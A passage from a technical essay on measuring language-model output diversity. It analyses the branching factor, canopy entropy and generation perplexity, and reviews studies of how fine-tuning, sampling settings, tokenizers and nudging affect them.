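- Whatever the text so far, the expected value of $Z_t$ is zero, because the model draws the token from the same distribution that defines the local entropy.
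- Differences at separate steps are uncorrelated. By the time the model draws a later token, the earlier difference is already fixed, and the later one still averages zero.
- The variance of the sum of N differences is therefore the sum of their variances. It is at most NC, where C is a limit on the variance at one step. Such a limit exists because computers store log-probabilities with limited precision.
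- Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves at most C/N.

Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can land far from its mean, then gives

$$P\left(\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} Z_t\right| \ge \epsilon\right) \le \frac{C}{N\epsilon^2}$$

For any tolerance ε, the chance of a larger gap shrinks to zero as the output gets longer.

Shannon's version of this result, the asymptotic equipartition property, assumes that the source of text is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout. Language models violate this assumption because their uncertainty changes as they write. Shannon needed it because he was proving that the average converges to a constant. Under the newer theorem, two averages over the same text only have to approach each other, even if both keep changing.

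The theorem connects an output's log-likelihood only to the local entropies along that output, which may differ from those in the rest of the tree. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a repetitive branch with 0.5 bits per token and the other half follow a varied branch with 2 bits per token. A single answer will give a BF of about 1.4 or 4, however long it is. Averaging the bits per token over several answers will bring the estimate closer to 1.25 bits, which corresponds to the correct BF of 2.4. When branches differ like this, the theorem does not support the suggestion Yang and colleagues make at one point that a single typical sequence is enough.

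The convergence is fast in experiments. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the spread of the average log-likelihood became small enough for practical use within about 20 tokens. They use exact entropies for short outputs and log-likelihood for longer ones, and recommend setting the threshold between 20 and 50 tokens. Mudireddy and colleagues generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In every case they plotted, the two averages stayed within two standard deviations of each other, even where the text became repetitive or ungrammatical.

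The substitution works only for text that the model sampled itself. When Mudireddy and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B over a *Harper's Magazine* article, the average of −log p was several standard deviations above the average local entropy. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, the average of −log p was several standard deviations below the average local entropy. The local entropies for this excerpt averaged 0.11 bits, apparently because the model had memorized the book.

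### Too few samples

Yang and colleagues warn against naive Monte Carlo estimation, which averages over a few sampled outputs. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and estimated the entropy of its responses from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples. The estimate rose with each increase in sample size. They attribute this to small samples missing rare parts of the tree where entropy is high, and advise treating published branching factors as lower bounds.

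They call this "systematic underestimation", which is too strong for the estimator above, because sums of local entropies give an unbiased estimate at any sample size, as the first section explained. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, studied the same issue for KL divergence, the quantity in the RLHF penalty. The naive estimator of KL divergence is also unbiased, but it is very noisy. They replaced each sampled log-ratio with its exact expected value at that step and proved that this keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases the variance. The estimator above does the same for entropy by using exact local entropies instead of sampled log-probabilities.

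An estimator that is right on average can still be too low most of the time. Suppose 99% of a model's outputs have an entropy rate of 0.2 bits and 1% have a rate of 5 bits, so the true mean is 0.248. A sample of 50 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare ones, which gives an estimate of 0.2. Otherwise the estimate is at least 0.296, which is too high. A published branching factor is therefore more likely to be an underestimate, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

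Log-likelihood takes less computation per output and adds little noise when outputs are long, but it has the same problem, because a path missing from the sample is missing from both calculations. Yang and colleagues expect ratios between models to be more reliable than absolute values, because the shortfall should be similar for models with output spaces of similar size. This may not hold for a base model and its fine-tuned version, since the base model may have more rare paths.

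### Tokenizers and sampling settings

BF counts options per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, and developers use different tokenizers. If a tokenizer stored "blue sky" and "blue sea" as single tokens, the red/blue model would produce the same three texts with the same probabilities, but it would choose among all three at the first step and then stop. Each path would have 1.5 bits of entropy over two steps, and BF would rise from 1.50 to 1.68.

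For a fixed set of texts, as in this example, a coarser tokenizer, with fewer and longer tokens, gives a larger BF because the same total entropy is spread over fewer steps. Yang and colleagues write that a coarser tokenizer tends to give a smaller BF. Either way, they are right that the raw BF of a Llama model should not be compared with that of a Qwen model.

Yang and colleagues instead compare models within a family, dividing the base model's BF by the fine-tuned model's. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the ratio reliably shows which is more concentrated, but its size still depends on the tokenizer. If a family's BFs are 4 and 2, a tokenizer that needed half as many tokens for the same texts would turn them into 16 and 4, doubling the ratio. They call the ratio tokenizer-invariant, which is too strong, though they also caution that ratios from different families show patterns rather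 than precise differences.

Sampling settings also change the effective number of options. For the four tokens after "So long and thanks for", the top-p cut at 0.9 that Yang and colleagues use lowers it from 3.4 to 2.8. The effect can be much larger when one token dominates. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the effective number is 2.8 before the cut and 1 after it. Top-p can thus remove all the uncertainty at a node where one token dominates but only some of it where several tokens are plausible, which may exaggerate the difference between a model that concentrates probability on one token and a model that spreads it out. The cut also affects length, since an output can end only where the end-of-text token survives the cut. Cheng and colleagues keep the 100 most probable tokens instead, so their BF values describe a different distribution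 even for the same model.

### Synonyms, length and shape

Two tokens count as two branches even if they mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues almost identically. Its BF for that choice is 2, although a reader would see hardly any variety. Formatting also adds to the count. *TreeAdv* found that some high-entropy positions mainly involve whitespace, brackets or LaTeX control symbols, and it keeps a list of tokens where its program must not branch.

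BF therefore doesn't replace comparing sampled answers. When Yang and colleagues compared it with Distinct-n, the correlation was strongly positive for some combinations of model and task, strongly negative for others, and absent for the rest. They interpret this as evidence that Distinct-n poorly reflects the underlying distribution. That is plausible because Distinct-n depends strongly on length, but the result isn't evidence that BF tracks differences in meaning.

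Dividing by length also removes information about the total number of effective outputs. A model with a BF of 2 has about a thousand if it writes ten tokens and about $10^{301}$ if it writes a thousand. Cheng and colleagues criticize BF for measuring the tree's width but ignoring its depth. They also show how much weight it gives to short outputs. In their example, half of a model's essays have two words, each chosen from 100 options, and the other half have ten words, each chosen from two. BF is about 14, even though five out of six of the model's words are chosen from only two options. Generation perplexity, which a later section explains, gives every token equal weight and is about 4.

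A single average BF doesn't show where a tree branches. Yang and colleagues compare two models that each write two tokens. The first chooses between two tokens at both steps. The second chooses among four tokens at the first step, and its second token is then certain. Both have four equally likely outputs and a BF of 2, but someone who wanted to steer the second model would have to act before its first token. To detect these differences, Yang and colleagues also calculate BF separately for successive stretches of five tokens.

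## What the branching factor shows before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuned Llama models have a branching factor two to five times lower than the base models they came from. Yang and Holtzman measured this in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, using models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9. On each of five tasks, they also varied how much information the prompt contained:

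| Task | What the model writes | What they added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Reasoned answers to exam questions | Worked examples |
| Cognac | Text on a given topic that avoids banned words | Banned words |
| BBCLatestNews | A news article | Words from the original, 15 at a time |
| Creative StoryGen | A story from a plot written by a person | Words from the plot, 25 at a time |
| Random Strings | A continuation of randomly chosen tokens | Random tokens, 15 at a time |

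The news articles date from 2024, after the Llama models' training data ends, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them.

### The size of the gap

The gap is usually widest at the start of an output, where BF can fall from about 12 in the base model to about 1.2 in the fine-tuned one. Over five tokens, a BF of 12 gives about 250,000 effective openings, compared with about 2.5 for a BF of 1.2. A BF of 1.2 is equivalent to having two equally likely options at about one token in four and only one option at the rest. The first version of the paper gave 12 and 1.2 as averages. The expanded version reports a tenfold gap mainly at the opening positions and an overall gap of two to five times.

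The ratio also depends on the task and the model family. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang's dissertation, which includes the same experiments, reports the highest ratio, about 10, for random strings. That case may exaggerate the loss of variety, because a chat model that receives gibberish as a user's message may reply that it doesn't understand, while a base model has to continue the gibberish. The ratios were smallest for OLMo 2, where the base model was compared with a version trained with DPO. BF also fell in Qwen3-4B, in news summarization and in a multilingual task. Most of these comparisons combine SFT with preference tuning, and a later section separates the stages.

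Yang and Holtzman calculated an impact score for four factors: fine-tuning, model size, model generation (Llama 2 or Llama 3) and the amount of information in the prompt. For each factor, they averaged the BF at each of its values, took the mean absolute difference between pairs of these averages, and divided it by the total for all four factors. Fine-tuning accounted for roughly 80% or more of the total on every task. Prompt information and model size came next for exam questions and news, while the change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 mattered more for stories and Cognac.

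These shares depend on which values the researchers chose to compare. Model size would probably have a larger share if the study had included much smaller models. The score also understates the effect of factors with many values, because it averages the differences between all pairs of values, including neighboring ones. If BF were 4, 3 and 2 at three levels of prompt information, the mean difference would be 1.33, although the full range is 2. Still, fine-tuning's share is so much larger than the others that it would probably rank first under other reasonable choices.

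More information in the prompt didn't always make the model more certain. Longer excerpts from news articles generally lowered BF, but longer lists of banned words raised it. The researchers also checked whether BF was low because models had seen similar prompts in training. They used Min-K%, a score based on the least probable 20% of a text's tokens, which tends to be high for text the model has seen. Its correlation with BF was negative for some models, positive for others and weak for the rest, so familiarity with the prompts doesn't explain the low BF.

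### The decline along an output

BF also tends to fall as an output gets longer. Yang and Holtzman calculated it for each stretch of five tokens and found a fairly smooth decline on most tasks, in both base and fine-tuned models. The amount of information in the prompt affected where BF started and how fast it fell, but the curves for one task ended at roughly the same level. BF fell even for random strings, where the prompt gives the model no subject to write about.

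To see whether fine-tuning causes this decline, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. They ran the test on base and fine-tuned versions of three models. BF jumped at that point and then generally fell again. In the fine-tuned versions, it stayed lower and fell back faster. The result was least clear for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose BF stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, a range in which estimation noise can distort the curve.

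The test shows that the decline doesn't require fine-tuning. Position alone can't explain it, because BF was high again at token 30 or 60 when the preceding text was random. Yang and his co-authors attribute the decline to the growing amount of the model's own text in its context, which they call autoregressive self-narrowing. Their test doesn't isolate that cause, because the random tokens were meaningless and also came from outside the model. Replacing the opening with sensible human writing would show which of the two differences matters.

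A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that surprising input raises BF. The prompt gave the model a task, a plan and one message from its environment, and asked for the next step. In one scenario, a warehouse robot was carrying a fragile package through a corridor. BF was higher when the message reported a cart blocking the way than when it reported normal progress. Random characters also raised BF, but the message about the cart made sense, so text doesn't have to be meaningless to raise it. The other scenarios involved a chess endgame, a faulty program and a search-and-rescue drone. The effect was largest in the less heavily fine-tuned models and sometimes close to zero in the others.

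Other researchers have found the opposite trend in base models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families the first 128 tokens of an encyclopedia article, a story or a program. The models continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1, with no top-p cut. Averaged over 5,000 samples, uncertainty per token rose as the output got longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported a rise for GPT-2 and an older type of neural network. When Cao and colleagues ran the models over human text, the average of −log p stayed level or fell slightly, so the rise isn't due to articles and stories becoming harder to predict as they go on.

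They attribute this to accumulating errors. Once unrestricted sampling has drawn a very unlikely token, the text no longer resembles the model's training data, so the next predictions are less certain. This happens more often in longer outputs. Larger models had this problem almost as much when writing prose, but less when writing code. Cao and colleagues link the lack of improvement in prose to its many rare words and ideas. A larger training set covers more of them, but it also adds new ones that appear only once.

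The two sets of results are compatible if top-p sampling explains the difference. Sampling with top-p at 0.9 removes most of the tokens that would derail the text. The random-prefix test inserts such tokens deliberately and produces the same jump in uncertainty. The model then continues with top-p on and adds few strange tokens, so BF can fall. The prompts also differed between the studies, so the sampling setting may not be the whole explanation. Either way, BF doesn't always decline when a model generates text one token at a time.

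The same work helps interpret the gap between base and fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues call a model calibrated if the entropy of its own outputs equals its log loss, the average of −log p on human text. Their base models had too much entropy by this standard, so some of the uncertainty that fine-tuning removes was excess rather than useful variety. But instruction tuning also raised log loss, meaning that the models assigned lower probabilities to human text. In the largest models, entropy ended up below log loss. Lowering a base model's temperature also reduced entropy and raised log loss.

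A higher log loss is evidence of lost coverage, because a model can predict varied human text well only if it gives probability to many different continuations. It doesn't prove that the model's answers vary less, since a model that had only switched to another style would also predict the old style badly. But entropy fell even without a top-p cut, so the sampling settings behind the BF figures can't fully explain the difference between base and fine-tuned models, though they may affect its size.

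### Sampling settings and majority votes

If a model has few plausible next tokens, changing the sampling settings should make little difference to its answers. Yang and Holtzman tested this on 200 questions from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1, each with and without a top-p cut at 0.9. Accuracy was highest at temperature 0.6 with the cut and lowest at temperature 1 without it.

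They also measured how much the results varied between repeated samples. They drew 64 answers per question at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, then repeatedly picked some at random to form majority votes. The table shows the standard deviation for a single answer and for a vote among 16, along with each model's BF at these settings. The R1-Distill models are Llama models trained further to write long chains of reasoning.

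| Model | BF | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy | Relative fall | Deviation, 1 answer | Deviation, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | – | – | – | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% | 27.8 | 9.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% | 27.1 | 9.1 |
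| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% | 31.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% | 36.4 | 14.1 |

At each size, the fine-tuned models were less sensitive to the settings than the base model. The difference was clearest at 70 billion parameters, where the two versions started with almost the same accuracy and the base model lost far more. Size also matters, because although *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes the change for fine-tuned models as typically below 10%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8%, slightly more than the 70B base model. The loss in accuracy depends on both how often a model draws an unlikely token and how much harm that token does, and a larger model may recover from a bad token more easily.

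Yang and Holtzman call BF a reliable predictor of how stable a model's answers are. Within each model size, a lower BF always goes with a smaller deviation, but the pattern fails across sizes. The two R1-Distill models share a BF of 1.23, but the deviation for a single answer is 14.3 for the larger model and 27.1 for the smaller one. The smaller model is about as variable as the 70B base model, whose BF is 1.31. One possible reason is that BF counts every choice of wording, while a vote depends only on the final answer. A larger model could vary its explanations just as much and still reach the same answer more often.

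Accuracy complicates the comparison too, because a model that always answers correctly has no variation in its score. Among the 8B models, lower BF goes with higher accuracy, so either could explain the smaller deviation. The best evidence that BF matters comes from the two Llama-3-70B models, which had nearly equal accuracy at these settings but deviations of 16.4 and 27.8.

The BF values themselves are close together. At temperature 0.6, the base and fine-tuned 70B models differ by only 0.03, far less than a two- to fivefold difference. But a small difference per token compounds over a long answer. Over 200 tokens, a BF of 1.31 gives roughly a hundred times as many effective outputs as a BF of 1.28. The researchers estimate the random variation in these values at about 0.01, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

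The reasoning models' low BF could be due to length, since BF tends to fall along an output and these models write long ones. The expanded paper therefore cuts MMLU outputs to the same lengths before comparing them. The R1-Distill models had a lower BF than the ordinary Instruct models at every length, including the shortest, so they are more concentrated from the start. This weakens the paper's original explanation, that long reasoning stabilizes answers because they come late in the output, where BF is low, though that effect may still contribute.

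### Resampling from the middle of an output

Yang and Holtzman also tested whether a model can still change course late in an answer. They took MMLU outputs from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, kept the text up to token 25 or token 200, and sampled a new continuation. Performance fell substantially at both points, with a sharp drop at token 200. They conclude that the model commits to a path early and that late departures from it lead to errors.

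The procedure as the dissertation describes it can't lower the average accuracy of single answers. The kept text and the new continuation are both sampled at random from the model, so together they form an ordinary rollout. If we kept the first token of each output in the red/blue tree from the first section and resampled the rest, "red" would still appear half the time, and "blue sky" and "blue sea" a quarter of the time each. Something else must have caused the drop, and the descriptions of the experiment suggest two possible causes.

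According to the introduction to the paper's first version, the model had to choose a token other than its top-ranked one. This is a much harsher test, because when the top token has a probability of 97%, the model must take branches that together have only 3%, and worse results would be unsurprising. The other possible explanation is voting. A figure caption in *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes a similar experiment in which majority votes were more accurate when the answers branched early. Answers that share their first 200 tokens also share any mistakes in them, so voting corrects fewer errors.

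Both explanations support the paper's advice to start parallel attempts early, while BF is still high. The dissertation applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by starting each output at a high temperature and lowering it as the text grows. Neither explanation shows that the model is committed to a path in any sense beyond the probabilities it assigns. Position is only a rough guide to where answers separate. A later section covers forking tokens, the individual tokens at which outcomes diverge.

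### Nudging a base model

One proposed explanation for why fine-tuning reduces BF so much is the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a base model already has most of an assistant's knowledge and skill, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with users. The base model's tree would then already contain the narrow subtrees of assistant-like text, and fine-tuning would mostly shift probability towards the first few tokens that lead into them. If so, starting a base model's response with those tokens should lower its BF without any training.

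Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, developed a way to do this. A large base model and a small fine-tuned model write the text together:

1. The base model writes for as long as its most probable token stays above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the probability drops below the threshold, the small model supplies one word.
3. The base model continues from the extended text.

They chose this rule after comparing base and fine-tuned models on the same answers. For Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems, when the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the fine-tuned model had a different top token more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught over 80% of the major disagreements, in which the fine-tuned model's top token was outside the base model's top three. Only 11% of positions fell below that threshold.

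In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team, 26 were called back, and the model had to work out how many didn't make the team. On its own, Llama-2-70B answered 21 without any working. With nudging, the small model opened with "Sure, I'd" and later added "So, let's". The base model then reasoned step by step and reached the correct answer, 17. In most tests the small model contributed about 10% of the tokens, largely formatting and transition words.

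Nudging brought the base models close to, or slightly above, the large fine-tuned models. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Family | Large base model | Small fine-tuned model | Both, with nudging | Large fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The most striking case was a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of the problems alone and the small fine-tuned model solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. The small model seems to have supplied a method that the base model could carry out but rarely started by itself. The small model could hardly have supplied the answers, since it solved so few problems alone.

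Yang and Holtzman repeated the method to measure its effect on BF. Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of the text, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the extra words. On Just-Eval-Instruct, a collection of everyday requests, BF fell faster than when the base model continued its own text. Most of the added words came early in the output. On MMLU, BF fell more slowly, but the drop was still large.

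The large model's weights never changed, so this is good evidence that a base model has low-entropy continuations it rarely reaches by itself. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also describes a system that switches between a base model and its fine-tuned version while generating text, to keep some of the base model's variety. This system achieved a better balance of diversity and quality than adjusting the settings of either model alone.

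The BF result is harder to interpret than the benchmark scores because the method replaces the base model's choices exactly where that model is most uncertain. This removes the widest branching points, which would lower the BF of the combined text even if the base model became no more certain afterwards. The text after the early nudges is more informative because the base model writes most of it. A stricter test would stop nudging after the first few words and measure only the base model's uncertainty from there on.

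Nudging also doesn't show that fine-tuning lowers BF in the same way. Fine-tuning could also sharpen the probabilities throughout the tree. For example, a base model might give its favorite token a probability of 0.6, and the fine-tuned model might give it 0.99. This would count as agreement in the comparison by Fei and colleagues, which looks at how the models rank tokens, but BF would be much lower in the fine-tuned model. Their benchmark tests used greedy decoding, so they didn't measure variety. Comparing the local entropies of both models on identical text would help distinguish the effect of sharper probabilities from the effect of following a different path through the tree.

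The evidence is also weaker for newer kinds of training. Fei and colleagues leave open how well nudging works for complicated, multi-part instructions, and how it fits with later training that improves mathematics or programming. A few words of style may be enough to turn a base model into a polite assistant, but they may not account for everything that longer training recipes do to its outputs.

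## Canopy entropy: adding output length to the measure

Because the branching factor ignores a tree's depth, Cheng and colleagues use the total entropy without dividing it by length. They call this canopy entropy (CE*) because it covers all possible rollouts, as a canopy covers a forest. They also examine whether a model's longer answers are more or less uncertain per token than its shorter ones.

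A conference listing of the same work is titled *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, but the November 2026 revision refers to fine-tuning instead. The newer wording fits the experiments better because they compare base models with released Instruct versions, which can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning.

### The sum along a rollout

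Let $H_t$ be the local entropy at step t of a rollout, and let N be the step at which the model draws the end-of-text token. Canopy entropy is the expected sum of local entropies up to that point:

$$\text{CE}^\star = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right]$$

The expectation is over rollouts and, in a study with many prompts, over the prompts too. N counts the end-of-text token, so the output "red" in the small tree from the first section has N = 2.

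In that tree, canopy entropy is 1 bit at the root plus half of the 1 bit at the "blue" node. This gives 1.5 bits, the same as the entropy over the three complete outputs. Cheng and colleagues prove that the two always agree:

$$\text{CE}^\star = H(N, Y_{1:N} \mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the joint entropy of the output's length and its text, given the prompt. The proof has four steps:

1. Pad every output with end-of-text tokens forever. The padded sequence determines the length and the text, and they determine the padded sequence, so both descriptions have the same entropy.
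2. Apply the chain rule. The entropy of the padded sequence is the sum, over all steps, of the expected local entropy at that step.
3. Move the expectation outside the sum. This is safe even for an infinite sum, because local entropies are never negative.
4. Drop everything after the stop. The padding is certain, so those steps contribute zero, and the sum along each rollout ends at N.

Including the output length N in the joint entropy doesn't change the total, because the complete text determines its length. For a single prompt, canopy entropy therefore equals the total entropy from which Yang and colleagues derive the branching factor, and its exponential is the effective number of outputs.

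The theorem also has a classical counterpart. Böcherer and Amjad (2013), in *Informational Divergence and Entropy Rate on Rooted Trees with Probabilities*, call it the Leaf Entropy Lemma and trace it to lecture notes by the information theorist James Massey, who used such trees to analyze codes with codewords of different lengths. If $Q_j$ is the probability that a rollout passes through node j, and $H_j$ is the local entropy there, the lemma is

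$$H(\text{leaves}) = \sum_j Q_j H_j$$

*Rooted Trees with Probabilities Revisited* (Böcherer, 2013) proves it by pruning. When all the children of a node $j$ are leaves, cutting them off makes $j$ a leaf and lowers the entropy over leaves by exactly $Q_j H_j$. Repeating this until only the root is left removes all the entropy, so the removed amounts add up to the original total. In the red/blue tree, cutting "sky" and "sea" removes ½·1 bit, and then cutting "red" and "blue" removes the remaining 1 bit.

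Canopy entropy leaves out variety in the prompts. Herbold and Lemmerich build a larger tree that also contains the user's choice of wording, such as "capital scotland" instead of a full question, and the reader's interpretation of the answer. By the chain rule, including the prompts would add their entropy to the total.

### Length uncertainty and content uncertainty

Canopy entropy, being equal to this joint entropy, splits into two parts:

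$$\text{CE}^\star = H(Y_{1:N} \mid N, X) + H(N \mid X)$$

The term $H(N \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about how long the output will be. The other term is the uncertainty about its content that remains once the length is known. In the red/blue tree, the output is equally likely to have two or three steps, so length contributes 1 bit. A two-step output must be "red", which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about content. A three-step output is equally likely to be "blue sky" or "blue sea", which leaves 1 bit. Since the two lengths are equally likely, content contributes 0.5 bits on average, and the total is 1.5 bits.

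The length term in this split can be large even when the model is never uncertain about whether to stop. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a step of generation is equivalent to two decisions: whether to stop and, if not, which token to write. In the red/blue tree, the first decision is never uncertain, because the model always continues from the root, always stops after "red" and always continues after "blue". The length still has a full bit of entropy, because the choice of color determines it.

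The split between length and content also depends on the tokenizer. If "blue sky" and "blue sea" were single tokens, all three outputs would have two steps, so all 1.5 bits would come from content. The total would not change, because canopy entropy depends only on the probabilities of the model's complete texts. This is an advantage over the branching factor.

Length uncertainty makes up little of the canopy entropy of long outputs. Cheng and colleagues stop every rollout at 4,000 tokens. Even if all 4,000 possible lengths were equally likely, the entropy of the length would be only 8.3 nats (entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the main experiments, every canopy entropy for story writing is at least 445 nats, so length uncertainty accounts for less than 2% of it. Length affects canopy entropy mostly because longer outputs have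 more steps at which uncertainty can accumulate.

### A narrower tree can be larger

Generation perplexity, or GenPPL, converts canopy entropy back into a number of options per token. It is the exponential of the total divided by the mean output length:

$$\text{GenPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\text{CE}^\star}{\mathbb{E}[N]}\right)$$

The red/blue tree has a mean length of 2.5 steps, so its entropy per step is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 bits and its GenPPL is $2^{0.6} \approx 1.52$.

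Compare it with a deeper tree in which the model makes six choices in a row, each between a token with probability 0.92 and one with probability 0.08, and then always stops. Each choice has only 0.40 bits of entropy, but there are six of them:

| | Red/blue tree | Six 92/8 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy entropy | 1.5 bits | 2.41 bits |
| Length uncertainty | 1 bit | 0 |
| Content uncertainty | 0.5 bits | 2.41 bits |
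| Mean length, including the stop | 2.5 | 7 |
| Entropy per step | 0.60 bits | 0.34 bits |
| GenPPL | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| Effective number of outputs | 2.83 | 5.33 |
| Chance that two outputs are identical | 37.5% | 38.5% |

The deeper tree is narrower at a typical step but has nearly twice as many effective outputs. Fine-tuning could change a model in the same way if it made each choice more predictable but answers longer. In that case, a lower branching factor wouldn't mean that the model had fewer possible answers.

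A higher canopy entropy doesn't guarantee less repetition. Two outputs of the deeper tree are identical slightly more often than two outputs of the red/blue tree. The deeper tree's most probable text comes up 61% of the time, and much of its entropy comes from 63 rarer variants. Like the branching factor, canopy entropy also counts synonyms as different outputs, so a model could raise its canopy entropy just by writing more sentences that it could word in several ways.

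### Equal weight for tokens or for outputs

GenPPL and BF differ in the order of averaging. If S is the sum of local entropies along a rollout, then $r = S/N$ is that rollout's entropy rate. BF averages the rates, while GenPPL divides the average sum by the average length:

$$\text{BF} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S}{N}\right]\right) \qquad \text{GenPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{\mathbb{E}[N]}\right)$$

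BF thus weights every output equally, whatever its length, while GenPPL weights every token equally, so longer outputs count for more. Böcherer and Amjad show this per-token weighting for trees in general. The mean length $\mathbb{E}[N]$ equals the sum of the probabilities $Q_j$ of passing through each node $j$, so dividing both sides of the Leaf Entropy Lemma by the mean length gives an average of local entropies in which node $j$ has weight $Q_j/\mathbb{E}[N]$. This average is the expected local entropy at a position picked at random from thousands of the model's outputs joined end to end.

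The two measures are close for the red/blue tree, at 1.50 and 1.52, but they can differ a lot on real models. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered mathematics problems by sampling from its 5,000 most probable tokens, and had a BF of 1.63 and a GenPPL of 4.95. A typical answer was fairly predictable, and a small number of long, very uncertain answers probably accounted for most of the entropy. The standard error was 1.5 for GenPPL and 0.05 for BF, which also suggests that a few prompts had a large influence.

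Cheng and colleagues recommend BF for stories, because people judge a story as a whole, and GenPPL for exam questions and sentence completion. They also prefer GenPPL for mathematics and code, because correctness there depends on every step, with BF as a secondary measure of how much whole solutions vary. Neither BF nor GenPPL measures correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake every time can have low values of both.

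### The length–entropy correlation

Whether BF or GenPPL is larger depends on how the entropy rate varies with length. For a single prompt, the relationship is exact:

$$\log \text{GenPPL} = \log \text{BF} + \frac{\text{Cov}(N, r)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

When longer outputs tend to have higher entropy rates, the covariance is positive and GenPPL is larger than BF. For the red/blue tree, the formula gives 0.583 + 0.017 = 0.6 bits, as it should.

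Cheng and colleagues report the corresponding correlation, $\rho(N, r_N)$, which lies between −1 and 1. They compute it separately for each prompt, from the lengths and entropy rates of that prompt's rollouts. If they pooled rollouts across prompts, a story request with long, uncertain answers and a date request with short, predictable ones would together produce a positive correlation, even if length and entropy rate were unrelated within each prompt.

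To combine correlations across prompts, they apply Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, then average the results and convert back. For correlations of 0 and 0.9, this gives about 0.63, compared with 0.45 for a plain average. They also report Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which don't assume a linear relationship.

In the red/blue tree, the rate is 1/2 bit for outputs of two steps and 2/3 bit for outputs of three, so the correlation is 1. This is a weak result because, with only two lengths, any difference in rate gives a correlation of 1 or −1.

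Cheng and colleagues interpret a positive correlation between output length and entropy rate to mean that long outputs stay informative instead of becoming redundant, but a predictable opening can also produce one. Suppose a model starts every answer with the same ten tokens and then has 1 bit of entropy per token. A 20-token answer has an entropy rate of 0.5 bits per token, and a 100-token answer has a rate of 0.9. The rate rises with length even though the tokens after the opening are equally uncertain in both answers. An unusually uncertain opening has the opposite effect. Interpreting the correlation therefore also requires a curve of local entropy by position.

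### Two versions of the branching factor

One formula in the paper doesn't match the branching factor defined above. In an appendix that compares BF with GenPPL, Cheng and colleagues write

$$\log \text{BF} = \sum_n P(N = n)\,\frac{H(Y_{1:n} \mid N = n, x)}{n}$$

This formula computes the entropy among all outputs of length n and divides it by n. For the red/blue tree, the entropy is 0 bits among two-step outputs and 1 bit among three-step outputs. The average rate is ½·0 + ½·⅓ = 1/6 bit per step, so BF is $2^{1/6} \approx 1.12$. Using local entropies along the path instead gives a BF of 1.50.

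The formula gives a lower value because it conditions on the length. In this tree, the length reveals whether the first word was "red" or "blue", so the formula doesn't count that bit. But the length isn't available when the model generates the first word.

The reported figures use the path version. According to the appendix on estimation, the program averages S/N over the rollouts, as in the estimator of Yang and colleagues. The conditional version would be nearly impossible to estimate, because few of a hundred long answers to one prompt have exactly the same length.

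The difference affects the paper's example of two-word and ten-word essays. The conditional formula gives a BF of 14, while the path version gives about 12 if the two kinds of essay use different words, so that the first word reveals the length. For outputs of several hundred tokens, the gap should usually be small, because length carries only a few nats, spread over many steps.

### Estimating canopy entropy from samples

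The estimation procedure is the same as for BF through the step of summing local entropies along each rollout. Cheng and colleagues generate M rollouts for each of P prompts, with M = P = 100, for a total of 10,000 rollouts per model and task. They count the end-of-text token as a possible next token at each step, and they cut off any rollout that reaches T tokens. The average of the sums estimates canopy entropy, and the average rollout length estimates the mean length.

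GenPPL, BF and the length–entropy correlation are all computed from the same sums and lengths. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the whole project took 30 to 40 hours of GPU time, nearly all of it spent generating text.

They also prove a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

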